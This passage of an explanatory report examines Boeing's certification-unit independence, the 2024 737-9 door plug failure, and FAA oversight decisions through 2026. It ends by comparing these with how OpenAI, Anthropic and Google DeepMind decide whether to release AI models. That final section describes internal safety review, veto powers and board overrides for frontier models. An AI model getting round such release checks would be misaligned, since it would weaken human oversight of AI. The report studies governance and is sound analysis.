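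These figures have a more basic problem as a measure of independence, because the pressure members report doesn't always show how they acted. The South Carolina members felt pressure and did their duty anyway. The MAX members who raised doubts about MCAS dropped them after colleagues explained them away, and some of those members might have answered "no" to a question about interference. A survey of perceived pressure could therefore have missed the most important failure. Measuring independence directly would require rechecking a sample of approvals to see whether the members had made the right decisions.

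### Why the expert panel received no metrics

The panel asked Boeing for measures of how well its ODA reforms were working and received none. It concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring the reforms. Yet Boeing had released in August 2022, six months before the panel first met, results from its first outside survey.

The panel very likely knew of that survey, since Boeing had conducted some of the seven surveys the panel analyzed. The most plausible explanation is that it wanted something more specific, because readers cannot tell from a single percentage for the whole unit whether the ombudsperson, the training or the new supervisors made a difference. But Boeing describes the yearly survey as a way to understand the progress of these same initiatives, so it is odd that the company offered no figures when the panel asked.

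In February 2024, the month the panel finished, Boeing asked unit members to rate each of its reforms. Depending on the reform, 73 to 95 percent considered it effective. The timing suggests Boeing was responding to the panel's criticism, though the company has not said so. The ratings show that the reforms were popular, but members could approve of a reform, such as the new digital badges, without ever having needed it.

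Boeing's personnel records would be better evidence. The company could count interference complaints and the share that investigators upheld. It could also compare the raises, ratings and transfers of members who had recently refused an approval with those of members who had not. That comparison would test the panel's concern about pay directly and would not depend on anyone's willingness to complain.

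### Pressure to approve a 737 MAX

On September 12, 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines totaling $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one violation, a Boeing employee outside the ODA pressed an ODA unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft did not comply with the applicable standards.

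The fines also covered hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's Renton factory and a supplier's factory in Wichita, two aircraft that were not airworthy when Boeing presented them for airworthiness certificates, and actions related to the door plug that blew out in January 2024. The FAA published only a total, so it is not known how much of the fines was for the pressure.

Boeing paid the full $3.1 million fine in January 2026. Neither Boeing nor the FAA announced the payment, which became public only when Reuters reported it that September, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*. The fine was the largest the law allowed, but it was a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. The possibility of such a fine would not much worry a manager who was facing a late delivery. Publicity might have been a stronger deterrent, but Boeing avoided most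 of it for eight months.

The case is weak evidence against the new reporting structure. The violations occurred around the time of the changeover to the new supervisors. The member was also judging a finished aircraft, and members who do that work may never have come under the new structure.

Pressure may be hardest to remove in production. Both South Carolina cases also came from a factory, one of them from the inspection of a finished 787. An inspector's refusal holds up a particular aircraft that a customer is waiting to collect, whereas an engineer's may delay a program by weeks. Boeing's reorganization helped engineers most, but the cases of pressure that the FAA has punished since the MAX crashes come mainly from production.

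The person who applied the pressure was outside the ODA, and the FAA did not identify that person as the member's supervisor. A change of supervisor limits what such a person can do to a member's career, but the person can still apply pressure. The FAA also did not say whether the member gave in. If the member refused, he or she remained independent despite improper pressure, as in the South Carolina case.

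The FAA penalized only one case of interference, but in a 2023 survey about 70 unit members reported interference during the previous year. Much of it may have been too minor to penalize, some members may have counted ordinary arguments, and others may never have filed a complaint. The number of FAA penalties is therefore a poor guide to how often interference occurs.

### Other possible causes of the improvement

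Even if interference has become less common, the new supervisors may not be the reason. The biggest reported improvement came between 2019 and May 2022, before Boeing finished moving the unit members. By then the engineering realignment, the separation of the ODA's administrators and the main protections in the 2020 law were in place.

The FAA had also become more demanding. In June 2022 it renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years instead of the usual five, and Ian Won of the FAA office overseeing Boeing told the company to make sure ODA members could raise concerns without pressure, even when a schedule or budget was at stake. Tom Galantowicz, who then led the ODA, told Aviation Week that the FAA had given every member at least one direct contact at the agency. He said Boeing was working on about 20 initiatives to improve the ODA.

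Dostert, the retired FAA engineer, had seen more progress at the FAA than at Boeing. He pointed out that the agency had delayed certification of the 777X and the largest MAX model and had halted 787 deliveries for more than a year. Stricter FAA oversight could reduce interference even if Boeing's organization stayed the same, because a program manager who expects the FAA to reject a weak document gains little by pressuring the unit member who reviews it first.

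The new structure is a more plausible cause of the fall in the survey figure between 2023 and 2024, because 2024 was its first full year. But the door plug accident happened at the start of that year. The FAA then sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limited 737 production, and Boeing's leaders repeatedly told employees to put safety ahead of output. With fewer aircraft due, managers also had less reason to rush anyone. The figure might therefore have fallen that year even under the old supervisors.

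The unit members who work for Boeing's suppliers are a rough comparison group, since they presumably kept their own managers when Boeing reorganized. In 2022, 9.6 percent of those who responded had perceived interference, compared with 3.4 percent in 2023 and none in 2024. If they reported as much improvement as the Boeing employees whose supervisors changed, something else probably helped both groups, such as the new law, the FAA's attention or better training.

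This comparison is suggestive at best. Boeing has not said how many supplier representatives answered, and if there were only 60, 3.4 percent would be two people. De Luis worried that members from outside the company would find it especially hard to resist pressure, because Boeing could drop them at any time. A result of zero might mean that nobody interfered with them or that they were unwilling to report it.

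Boeing could make a much better comparison with data it probably already has. It moved its unit members over about two years, so when they answered the 2022 and 2023 surveys, some had new supervisors and others still had their old ones. Both groups worked under the same law and FAA scrutiny. If interference fell sooner among the members who had moved, that would suggest the change in supervisors caused much of the drop.

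The groups would have to be similar in other ways, and they might not be, because Boeing may have started with the sites or disciplines where the move was easiest. The survey's questions about job function and location would help correct for that. The same data could show whether engineering members improved more than the inspectors who seem to have stayed in the business unit. Such an analysis would meet the panel's request for a way to evaluate the new structure, but Boeing has not published one.

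## Production work outside the engineering realignment and the 2024 door plug failure

The 2019 realignment moved engineers under the chief engineer, but most mechanics, factory managers and inspectors stayed in the business units. The directors' recommendations, as Boeing published them, did not propose moving these workers. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had not put back the four bolts that secured it.

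### Who quality staff reported to

In January 2019 Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, a vice president of Commercial Airplanes, ran quality for Boeing's airliners (Bend Bulletin, *Boeing overhauls quality controls*, 2019). The company planned to cut about 450 of its just over 3,000 inspector jobs in the Seattle area that year, and perhaps as many in 2020 (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Boeing's overhaul of quality controls hits inspector jobs*). Inspectors objected, citing a recent quality audit that had missed one of its targets (Gates, *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*, 2019). Boeing said after the door plug accident that it had added inspectors since 2019, so it evidently changed course. But the September 2019 reform gave the chief engineer no obvious way to stop such a cut, since the inspectors did not work for him.

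By 2023 a "total quality" team at Commercial Airplanes oversaw the quality system, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's final accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). One of the team's four groups handled quality on the aircraft programs, so inspectors on the 737 line probably reported to quality managers and not to the factory managers whose work they checked. It is unclear whether the team's vice president reported directly to the head of Commercial Airplanes.

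In February 2024 Stan Deal, who then held that job, created the post of senior vice president for quality and appointed Elizabeth Lund to it. She took charge of quality control and quality assurance, according to Phelps in *Hoping For Five Aces, Boeing Reshuffles Top Management Team*, and reported directly to Deal, according to Flying's *Boeing Changes Leadership of 737 Program*. Lund had previously run the airplane programs, The Air Current reported.

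The new post moved quality closer to the top of Commercial Airplanes but kept it within that division. Lund reported to the executive who was also responsible for building and delivering the aircraft. Stephanie Pope, who replaced Deal in March 2024, was already Boeing's chief operating officer, with responsibility for quality across the company. She held both jobs for a time, during which an inspector who wanted to take a complaint above the head of Commercial Airplanes to the chief operating officer would have reached the same person.

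Doug Ackerman, who had been in charge of supply chain and fabrication quality, succeeded Lund when she retired at the end of 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Names New Head of Quality for Commercial Aircraft Unit* (2024). In late 2025, when he was still a Boeing vice president, he expected production to improve through many small changes over a long time, according to Chokshi's *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’* (2025). He very likely reports to Pope, so inspectors apparently still report to the chief executive through the head of the business unit, while the main reporting line for airliner engineers goes outside the unit.

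### How the aircraft left the factory without its bolts

A door plug fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra emergency exit. On the 737-9 it is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. Twelve fittings keep it from moving outward as long as it cannot slide upward, and four bolts prevent it from sliding. Investigators said even one bolt would have been enough to prevent the accident, according to Michigan Public (2025).

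Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had installed the door plug, and the bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Renton on August 31, 2023. The next day Boeing workers found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug, and Spirit's contractors at Renton had to replace them. On September 6 a Spirit mechanic recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found that they had only been repainted. (Spirit later said he had confused the aircraft with another.) Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected the work again on September 11.

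Up to this point Boeing's checks had worked. Its staff had twice refused bad work, even though the aircraft was moving down the production line. But by September 17 the aircraft had reached the last of the line's ten positions with the rivets still unrepaired.

Workers had to take out the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets, and only Boeing's own door team was allowed to do that. Boeing's procedures also required a removal record, which cancels the earlier approval of the part, lists the steps for restoring it and specifies who must sign for each step. Managers knew about the requirement. The factory's tracking log for the evening of September 17 includes a note that the record had to be written before any removal.

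At 7 the next morning, someone added another entry that a mechanic was opening the door. The one member of the 24-person door team who usually opened plugs was on leave that day and the next. A team lead on duty told his manager that opening a plug would require special tools. He later told investigators that he did not have those tools and had never opened a plug. Somebody opened the plug that morning. Nobody created a removal record, and no one the NTSB questioned admitted to knowing who had opened it.

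Spirit's workers replaced the rivets, and someone closed the plug on the evening of September 19, when no one from the door team was on duty. At about 6:39 p.m., while discussing putting the cabin interior back, a Boeing employee sent colleagues a photograph that shows the plug closed and three of the four bolt positions empty, with the fourth out of view. Securing plugs was not part of the second shift's work, and nobody on duty would have known how to do it.

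On September 20 an inspector gave final approval for the stage of work that included the rivet repair. She checked that colleagues had signed for each step but did not look at the aircraft. Wall panels already covered the plug, and without a removal record she could not tell from the paperwork that anyone had opened it.

Boeing missed another chance to catch the mistake. Workers had inspected that part of the fuselage before the repair and should have marked each inspection step to be repeated afterward. They marked the steps incorrectly, so no one reinspected the area, where an inspector might have noticed the empty bolt holes.

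Alaska Airlines received the aircraft about three months before the accident. The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch during the flights after delivery. On January 5, about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon, it broke away at 14,830 feet. The two seats closest to the hole were empty, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries.

### What Boeing already knew

The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's failure to give factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process. It named the FAA's weak oversight as a contributing cause.

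Boeing's instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and listed more exceptions than cases where the rule applied. Boeing had revised it substantively 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing or the FAA identified 16 compliance problems involving the instruction. One of the problems Boeing disclosed was a wing panel that had come off in flight.

Employees filed 35 reports about the instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, though some may have come after the accident. In June 2023 Boeing opened a formal risk review of removals. On July 24, eight weeks before somebody opened the plug, it sent employees another reminder about the paperwork. Boeing had not finished the review by the time of the accident, and it did not issue the resulting revision until June 2024.

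Inexperience made the unclear instruction more dangerous. Boeing lost many veteran workers after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic. It then hired quickly from 2022, and many of the new workers had never worked in manufacturing. The 737 program's general manager estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from nearly half to 25 or 30 percent in a decade. Boeing never formally assessed the risk of this change. New door workers learned by watching colleagues, and Boeing kept no record of which tasks they had learned.

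Boeing's safety management system had been in operation since June 2021, but the company had not yet fully extended it to the 737 line. The NTSB asked 15 production-line employees and contractors about the system, and none could explain what it was.

The investigators could not determine whether schedule pressure contributed to the door plug failure. Most of the production workers they interviewed said the pressure was a normal part of the job, though a few feared reprisal for raising concerns. The NTSB planned a wider survey of Boeing employees for October 2024, but a seven-week machinists' strike began in September. The board eventually dropped the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions at the factory in 2023.

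### Whether the failure counts against the reform

A good defense of the engineering realignment is that it could hardly have changed how the mechanics, door manager and inspectors involved in the door plug failure behaved. Their reporting lines were much the same as before 2019, and the failure did not involve a program manager overruling an engineer or a unit member approving a bad design.

Making inspectors more independent might not have helped either. A different supervisor can protect an inspector who wants to reject an aircraft, but the inspector who gave the final approval did not know of a reason to reject this one, and nobody is known to have pressured her. If she had reported to the chief engineer or the safety chief, she would have seen the same paperwork with the same record missing.

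Engineering played some part in the failure, however. The plug's design allowed workers to close it and cover it with a wall panel while the bolts were missing. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit designed two extra devices that hold the plug down and block the wall panel unless they are engaged. They also designed cords that leave removed bolts hanging in view. Boeing also discovered that an engineering drawing called for a check of the plug that none of the 737's factory work plans included. Its engineers decided the check was unnecessary, but nobody had noticed the mismatch before. Spirit owned the design, so the criticism of Boeing's engineers is weaker, but a review of what happens when a mechanic forgets the bolts could have led to the same fix years earlier.

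The central safety organization is harder to defend, because its responsibilities extended beyond design from the start. Boeing's *10 fundamental changes* promised that the organization would "review all aspects of product safety," which included missing removal records. Boeing had also given it employees' anonymous reports to review, so it should have had access to many of the warnings.

The safety organization needed to recognize that workers often removed parts from aircraft without a record, and the June 2023 review shows that Boeing had recognized this. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing," according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025). The organization did not need to predict that someone would forget these particular bolts, which seems to have been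 an isolated error, since airlines found the plugs' bolts installed when they inspected the other 737-9s. However, any set of warnings looks obvious in hindsight, and 35 reports over five years is only about one every two months in a company that builds several models.

Boeing's main failure was therefore in acting on what it knew. Rewriting one instruction took a year, while the factory raised output with inexperienced workers. The central organization could collect reports and maintain the risk process, but Commercial Airplanes controlled the instruction, the training and the pace of the line. It is not publicly known whether the safety chief pressed for faster action without success or never asked. Either would be a failure of the 2019 reform, though not of its decision to move the engineers.

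Ruhmann came close to conceding the point in Boeing's 2025 safety report, where he wrote that the accident broadened the company's perspective and that Boeing learned how to extend the safety system "far beyond our engineering function."

### Safety work extended to the factories

After the accident, the FAA required Boeing to produce a safety and quality plan. *Written Testimony of Robert K. Ortberg* (2025) lists the plan's four aims as fewer defects, better training, simpler procedures and a stronger safety culture.

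Boeing rewrote the removal instruction and changed its software so that only people with extra training can start a removal record. This should improve the records, but it would not stop someone from opening a plug without creating one. New door workers must now watch a task, do it with help and then do it under supervision ten times. This training suits routine work better than opening plugs, because workers at Renton opened them on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and the accident aircraft's arrival, according to the factory's own records.

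A rule Boeing calls "move ready" addresses the accident more directly. A 737 can no longer advance to the next position until workers have finished specified tasks, unless managers assess the risk of moving it and plan how to control that risk. The rule's value depends on how often managers use this exception. The accident aircraft traveled the whole line with five bad rivets. If it had stopped early, the door team might have opened and closed the plug before anyone installed the insulation, walls and seats. Boeing has since introduced the rule on the 767, 777 and 787.

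The design-build audits are meant to find mismatches between drawings and factory work, like the forgotten plug check. Teams first choose structures and systems where a defect would be dangerous, such as the horizontal stabilizer. After the audit, they add controls and check whether they work. The audits bring engineers into the factory without changing anyone's supervisor. But the bolts went missing when workers had to undo an installation, and a team that watches a normal installation may learn little about that kind of work.

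In January 2025 Boeing's internal auditors began unannounced product inspections at five Commercial Airplanes sites. This is the clearest structural change in production oversight, because the auditors work outside the business unit. They report up to the chief financial officer, according to Flying's *Boeing Announces More Top Leadership Changes*. A factory manager cannot prepare for their visits or cut their pay. But the auditors see only a sample of the work, and the inspectors who check every aircraft still belong to Commercial Airplanes.

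Boeing also changed how it decides whether a factory can build faster. Before the accident, Boeing mainly considered whether it had enough parts and workers, according to the NTSB. Ruhmann's staff and the 737 program now also model whether a higher rate would weaken the checks that catch defects. The company worked with the FAA to refine six measures of factory health, including rework hours per aircraft, unfinished jobs when an aircraft leaves the factory, and the share of employees who are proficient.

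Few results are public. Boeing says employees filed nearly four times as many safety and quality reports in 2025 as in 2023, but its safety report gives no findings from the design-build or unannounced audits. Michael Graham, an NTSB board member, credited the company with at least 20 corrective actions before the final report came out. He also doubted that Boeing's 2023 systems would have prevented a similar accident even if workers had properly documented the door plug's removal.

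The best outside account comes from Brooke Vatheuer, Alaska Airlines' senior vice president of safety, who spent two years visiting Boeing's factories and asking for its data. She said in Oman Observer's *Boeing tackles quality with a ‘war on defects’* that by late 2025 far fewer unfinished aircraft were parked outside Renton and work inside had become more orderly and meticulous. These changes fit the aim of the "move ready" rule, but Boeing was also building under an FAA production limit for much of that time, which would have made it easier to keep the factory orderly.

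## What the FAA took back from Boeing and what it returned

When the FAA doubts Boeing's internal checks, it can step in regardless of whom Boeing's inspectors report to. It can limit production, as it did after the door plug accident, take back a delegated function and have its own staff do the work, or renew Boeing's ODA for a shorter period than usual.

| Date | What the FAA did |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
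| 2022 | Stopped Boeing from issuing them for the 787 |
| June 2022 | Renewed the ODA for three years instead of the usual five |
| January 2024 | Limited 737 production to 38 a month |
| June 1, 2025 | Renewed the ODA for another three years |
| September 29, 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some 737 MAXs and 787s, in alternating weeks |
| October 17, 2025 | Raised the 737 limit to 42 a month |
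| July 20, 2026 | Let Boeing issue certificates for all 737 MAXs and 787s |

The certificate dates come from statements the FAA made when it began the alternating weeks (FAA, 2025) and when it ended them (FAA, 2026). Boeing lost this authority years before the door plug accident, although *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, attributes the loss to that accident. After the MAX crashes, the FAA promised an in-person review of each new MAX, so the agency itself must have issued the certificate for the Alaska Airlines aircraft that left the factory without its door plug bolts.

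The FAA gave Boeing the same three-year renewal in 2025 as in 2022, although the accident and the expert panel's critical report had come in between. A short term makes Boeing justify another renewal sooner, this time by mid-2028. That deadline is more effective than the threat of refusal, because the FAA would have trouble doing the unit's work itself.

Boeing's own difficulties kept output below the production limit of 38 aircraft a month for more than a year, until the second quarter of 2025. The FAA allowed an increase in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025, *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*). The enthusiast site AvGeekery gives the new limit as 42.

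Boeing wants to build 47 737s a month but was still struggling to reach that rate in November 2026. It blamed delays in its Renton wing shop and said it would not rush, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026). The FAA has added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, where the company has opened another 737 line. But Boeing must pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line or speed up production, according to Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*.

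### The evidence for returning the certificates

The FAA justified the full return by saying that, over eight months, its inspectors and Boeing's had made "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when each issued the certificates.

Alternating weeks were a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were lenient. The aircraft came from the same factories in the same months, so neither group should have had much better aircraft to inspect. If Boeing's inspectors had been lenient, they should have recorded fewer faults per aircraft than the FAA's.

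If Boeing finished forty 737s a month, the FAA and Boeing would each have cleared about 160 in eight months. If inspectors typically found two minor faults per aircraft, each side would have recorded about 320, and a gap of more than 50 or so would be unlikely to arise by chance. The comparison would probably have shown whether Boeing's team was missing a fifth of the minor faults.

Comparing the FAA's inspection results with Boeing's could tell the FAA very little about rare, dangerous defects. Suppose one aircraft in 500 has a serious defect, and that the FAA's inspectors always catch it while Boeing's never do. There is about a 73 percent chance that none of the FAA's 160 aircraft has the defect, in which case neither team would report any and their records would look the same. Even if all 160 aircraft that Boeing cleared were later shown to be sound, the true rate of serious defects could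 still be as high as about one in 50.

Two teams can also agree because both miss the same problem. The missing bolts were behind a wall panel, so an inspector from either team could not have seen them in the finished cabin. Similar totals also don't show that the two teams would have found the same faults on the same aircraft, because they normally cleared different aircraft.

Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results. Managers had good reason not to pressure the inspectors during the trial, and could have held back a troublesome aircraft until the FAA's week, though there is no evidence that anyone did. The trial is good evidence that Boeing's inspectors can do the job when the FAA is watching closely, but weaker evidence of what they will do in a year or two, when late deliveries matter more to managers than a trial that ended in 2026.

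Outsiders cannot check even the narrower claim, because the FAA gave no figures and does not appear to have published the data. It did not say how many aircraft each side cleared, how serious the findings were, or how close two results had to be to count as comparable. It also did not explain why it counted eight months when the alternating weeks had run for more than nine.

A stronger test would be for FAA inspectors to recheck a random sample of the aircraft Boeing has just cleared, without telling Boeing in advance which ones. That would reveal at least the visible faults that Boeing's inspectors missed, and the FAA could keep doing it indefinitely. The agency says it will continue to inspect, audit and monitor production, but its announcement doesn't mention such rechecks.

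### Inspecting aircraft earlier in production

The FAA's other argument, made by its administrator, Bryan Bedford, is that the return would let its inspectors spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing. When the alternating weeks began, the agency said more inspectors would watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check that mechanics were following the approved design. They would also look at whether employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

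The door plug accident supports this argument. An FAA review of each finished aircraft did not prevent it, but an inspector on the factory floor in September 2023 might have noticed an open plug with no removal record. Many faults are easier to find before insulation and panels cover them.

However, this argument depends on the FAA being good at inspecting factories, which the Department of Transportation's inspector general had doubted in October 2024. His office found that FAA audits were "not comprehensive enough" to identify important discrepancies on Boeing's production line and that the agency had no effective system for overseeing Boeing's individual plants, according to Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production*. The office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, who then chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, said in *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report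 Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures* that these weaknesses limited the agency's ability to identify and resolve production problems at Boeing.

Both criticisms came well before the return, and the FAA may have improved since. But if its factory inspections are still weak, it has given up a check it knew how to do for one it did badly two years ago. It could instead have kept one certificate in ten, picked at random. That would have freed most of its inspectors' time and left Boeing unsure which aircraft the agency would look at.

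A more recent case shows that production faults can get past every check at the factory. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because Boeing was missing records of production checks, and the missed checks raised concern that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). The order is little evidence about the July decision unless the aircraft were built after it. Like the missing removal record at Renton, it suggests that records deserve as much attention as the aircraft themselves.

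The return also makes the independence of Boeing's inspectors more important. When a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to approve a noncompliant 737 MAX in 2023 or early 2024, the FAA was still issuing the airworthiness certificates. Now a unit member can also issue the certificate, and may be the last person who can stop the delivery. These inspectors are the unit members who seem to have stayed in the business unit when the engineers moved.

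On November 20, 2026, the inspector general's office announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. The office cited the door plug accident and several reports of shortcomings, including its own 2024 finding that FAA inspectors did not make sure suppliers carried out first article inspections. These inspections check that a supplier can make a part to the approved design. Focal News reported that the office had last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008. The FAA said it would cooperate fully.

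The audit will also examine the FAA's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*, a report by the German aviation site airliners.de. This may be the most useful part of the audit for judging the July decision, because the FAA needs a reliable way to assess risk if it wants to send its inspectors where they matter most.

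### The hold on the 737-10

The July decision concerned finished aircraft, but in design approval the FAA has kept more of the important work for itself. When it certified the 737-7, the smallest MAX, in August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, system safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It did not give a count of delegated tasks to compare with the first MAX, for which it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks by late 2016.

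On September 26, when the larger 737-10 was close to approval, Boeing disclosed a software problem affecting some MAX aircraft. After a missed approach, in which pilots break off a landing and climb away, changing the flight path can make automated vertical guidance unavailable on the next approach. This gives the crew extra work at a busy moment. Two days later the FAA said it would not certify the 737-10 until the issue was resolved, and Boeing's shares closed down 6.9 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US aviation authority delays Boeing 737 MAX 10 certification over software issue* (2026).

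The hold was brief. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reported on October 5 that an FAA review board had concluded the problem was not a safety concern because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. Boeing gave airlines interim procedures while it worked on a permanent fix. The FAA certified the aircraft on October 20.

WestJet, a Canadian airline, told Boeing about the problem after a test flight in November 2024, but Boeing did not tell other customers for nearly two years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*. Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that the problem was one of many bugs that had led US airlines to avoid updating the software.

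Boeing may have judged from the start that the software problem was not dangerous, and the FAA eventually agreed. But Boeing's other customers did not hear about it, even though by November 2024 the company had a central safety office, weekly safety reviews and a unified engineering function. The faulty disagree alert on the first MAX was a similar case. It isn't clear when the FAA first learned of the software problem.

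The hold also shows that the FAA can put far more pressure on Boeing by delaying an approval than by fining it. A 6.9 percent fall in the share price costs Boeing's shareholders billions of dollars, while the largest fine the law allowed for the violations around the door plug accident was $3.1 million. But the FAA needs a technical reason to delay an approval, and it no longer has one once its specialists decide that the problem is harmless.

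The 737-10 is the first airliner that the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 reform law, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. It has an improved angle-of-attack system, and its approval set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027, newly certificated 737s must have a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings and a way to silence erroneous stall and overspeed warnings. Existing MAX aircraft must have both by October 2029. Congress and the FAA can thus require a particular safeguard on every aircraft, which a change in who supervises Boeing's engineers could not guarantee.

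### Boeing's review of its certification process

Ortberg chose Doug Ackerman to review certification, a move reported on October 1 that could lead to the next change in Boeing's structure. According to Airways, Ortberg wants Ackerman to help "shape a future-state certification model," which could mean anything from better paperwork to new reporting lines.

Ackerman knows both engineering and the factory. He joined Boeing in 1990 and was once a chief engineer on the 777, overseeing the groups responsible for its safety, certification and performance. But as vice president of quality, he very likely reports to the head of Commercial Airplanes, so an executive from the business unit is reviewing a process that Boeing spent several years moving out of that unit's control.

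Speed is probably one of the aims. Ortberg said in September that Boeing could not yet begin the 777-9's flight tests for extended operations because a certification plan for an engine seal was incomplete. Extended operations take an airliner far from the nearest airport. Ackerman might reasonably recommend that certification staff work more closely with the programs and settle such plans earlier. The danger is that program leaders could regain influence over the people who decide whether the plans are good enough.

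The review could also correct weaknesses that the earlier reforms left. Ackerman could propose moving the ODA out of Ruhmann's office and under a separate executive. He could also propose that unit members who inspect finished aircraft get supervisors outside Commercial Airplanes, as the engineers did. The second change has become more urgent since July, but it would probably require Ackerman to recommend that his own division give up some people.

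Boeing could not make all of these changes alone. The FAA approved the merger of the two ODAs in 2019, and it would presumably have to approve a new structure for the unit too. If so, the FAA could ask for something in return, such as regular rechecks of the aircraft that Boeing clears or the right to approve removals from the unit.

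## What the Boeing case can and cannot tell AI companies about safety teams

The United States has no equivalent of an aircraft type certificate for AI models, so who can hold back a release depends mostly on the developer's own rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published such rules. These documents explain fairly well who reviews a model, but they leave out much of what mattered at Boeing, such as who sets the reviewers' pay.

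### Who decides before a release

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an appendix of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, for the details of who decides.

Under that framework, OpenAI's staff test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and put the results in a capabilities report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a safeguards report, which explains the ways severe harm could occur and how well the safeguards would prevent it. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones.

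The group cannot block a release. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, may accept any remaining risk, and may decide without the group's participation. He also appoints its members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

OpenAI's board can overrule him. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) when it reorganized its business as a for-profit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. Under the memorandum, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety matters, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of its stockholders, a restriction that Boeing's directors do not have.

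The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the for-profit board but may attend its meetings. When the reorganization took effect in October 2025, he was the only director who did not sit on both boards. The nonprofit had a year to increase the number of such directors to at least two, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

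In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar," according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the advisory group, the chief executive or the board committee was decisive. So although the decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a product, it does little to show that anyone can force it to.

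Anthropic gives its safety official a formal part in deciding whether development and deployment of its models can go ahead. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report on its models. Colleagues, and usually outside experts, criticize the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and make that decision.

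The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, normally receive the report after that decision. The one exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. Both then have to approve the report.

The policy requires approval from both the chief executive and the officer, so the officer presumably has a veto, which Boeing has never claimed for its own safety chief. But the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two, and it leaves open who can replace the officer. If the chief executive has that power, they could get around a veto by appointing a new officer.

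Anthropic's report also differs from a type certificate in its timing. The company publishes one every three to six months rather than with every release, although a significantly more capable model requires its own analysis. The officer approves "relevant" decisions about individual models, so there is a check between reports.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divides the review among committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, several bodies were to review and approve Google's response when tests suggested that a model was nearing a dangerous level of ability. They included the laboratory's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not identify who could overrule them. Google revised it that September, so the arrangement may have changed.

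### The reporting lines compared

The table covers only Boeing, OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google DeepMind's 2025 framework had too little on these points to fill a column.

| Point | Boeing | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and assignment of reviewers | The engineering function, for engineering unit members | Undisclosed, except that the chief executive or his designee appoints the advisory group | Undisclosed |
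| Budget and computing resources | Very likely the aircraft programs, for most engineering hours | The chief executive or his designee | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees whether resources are sufficient; who grants them is undisclosed |
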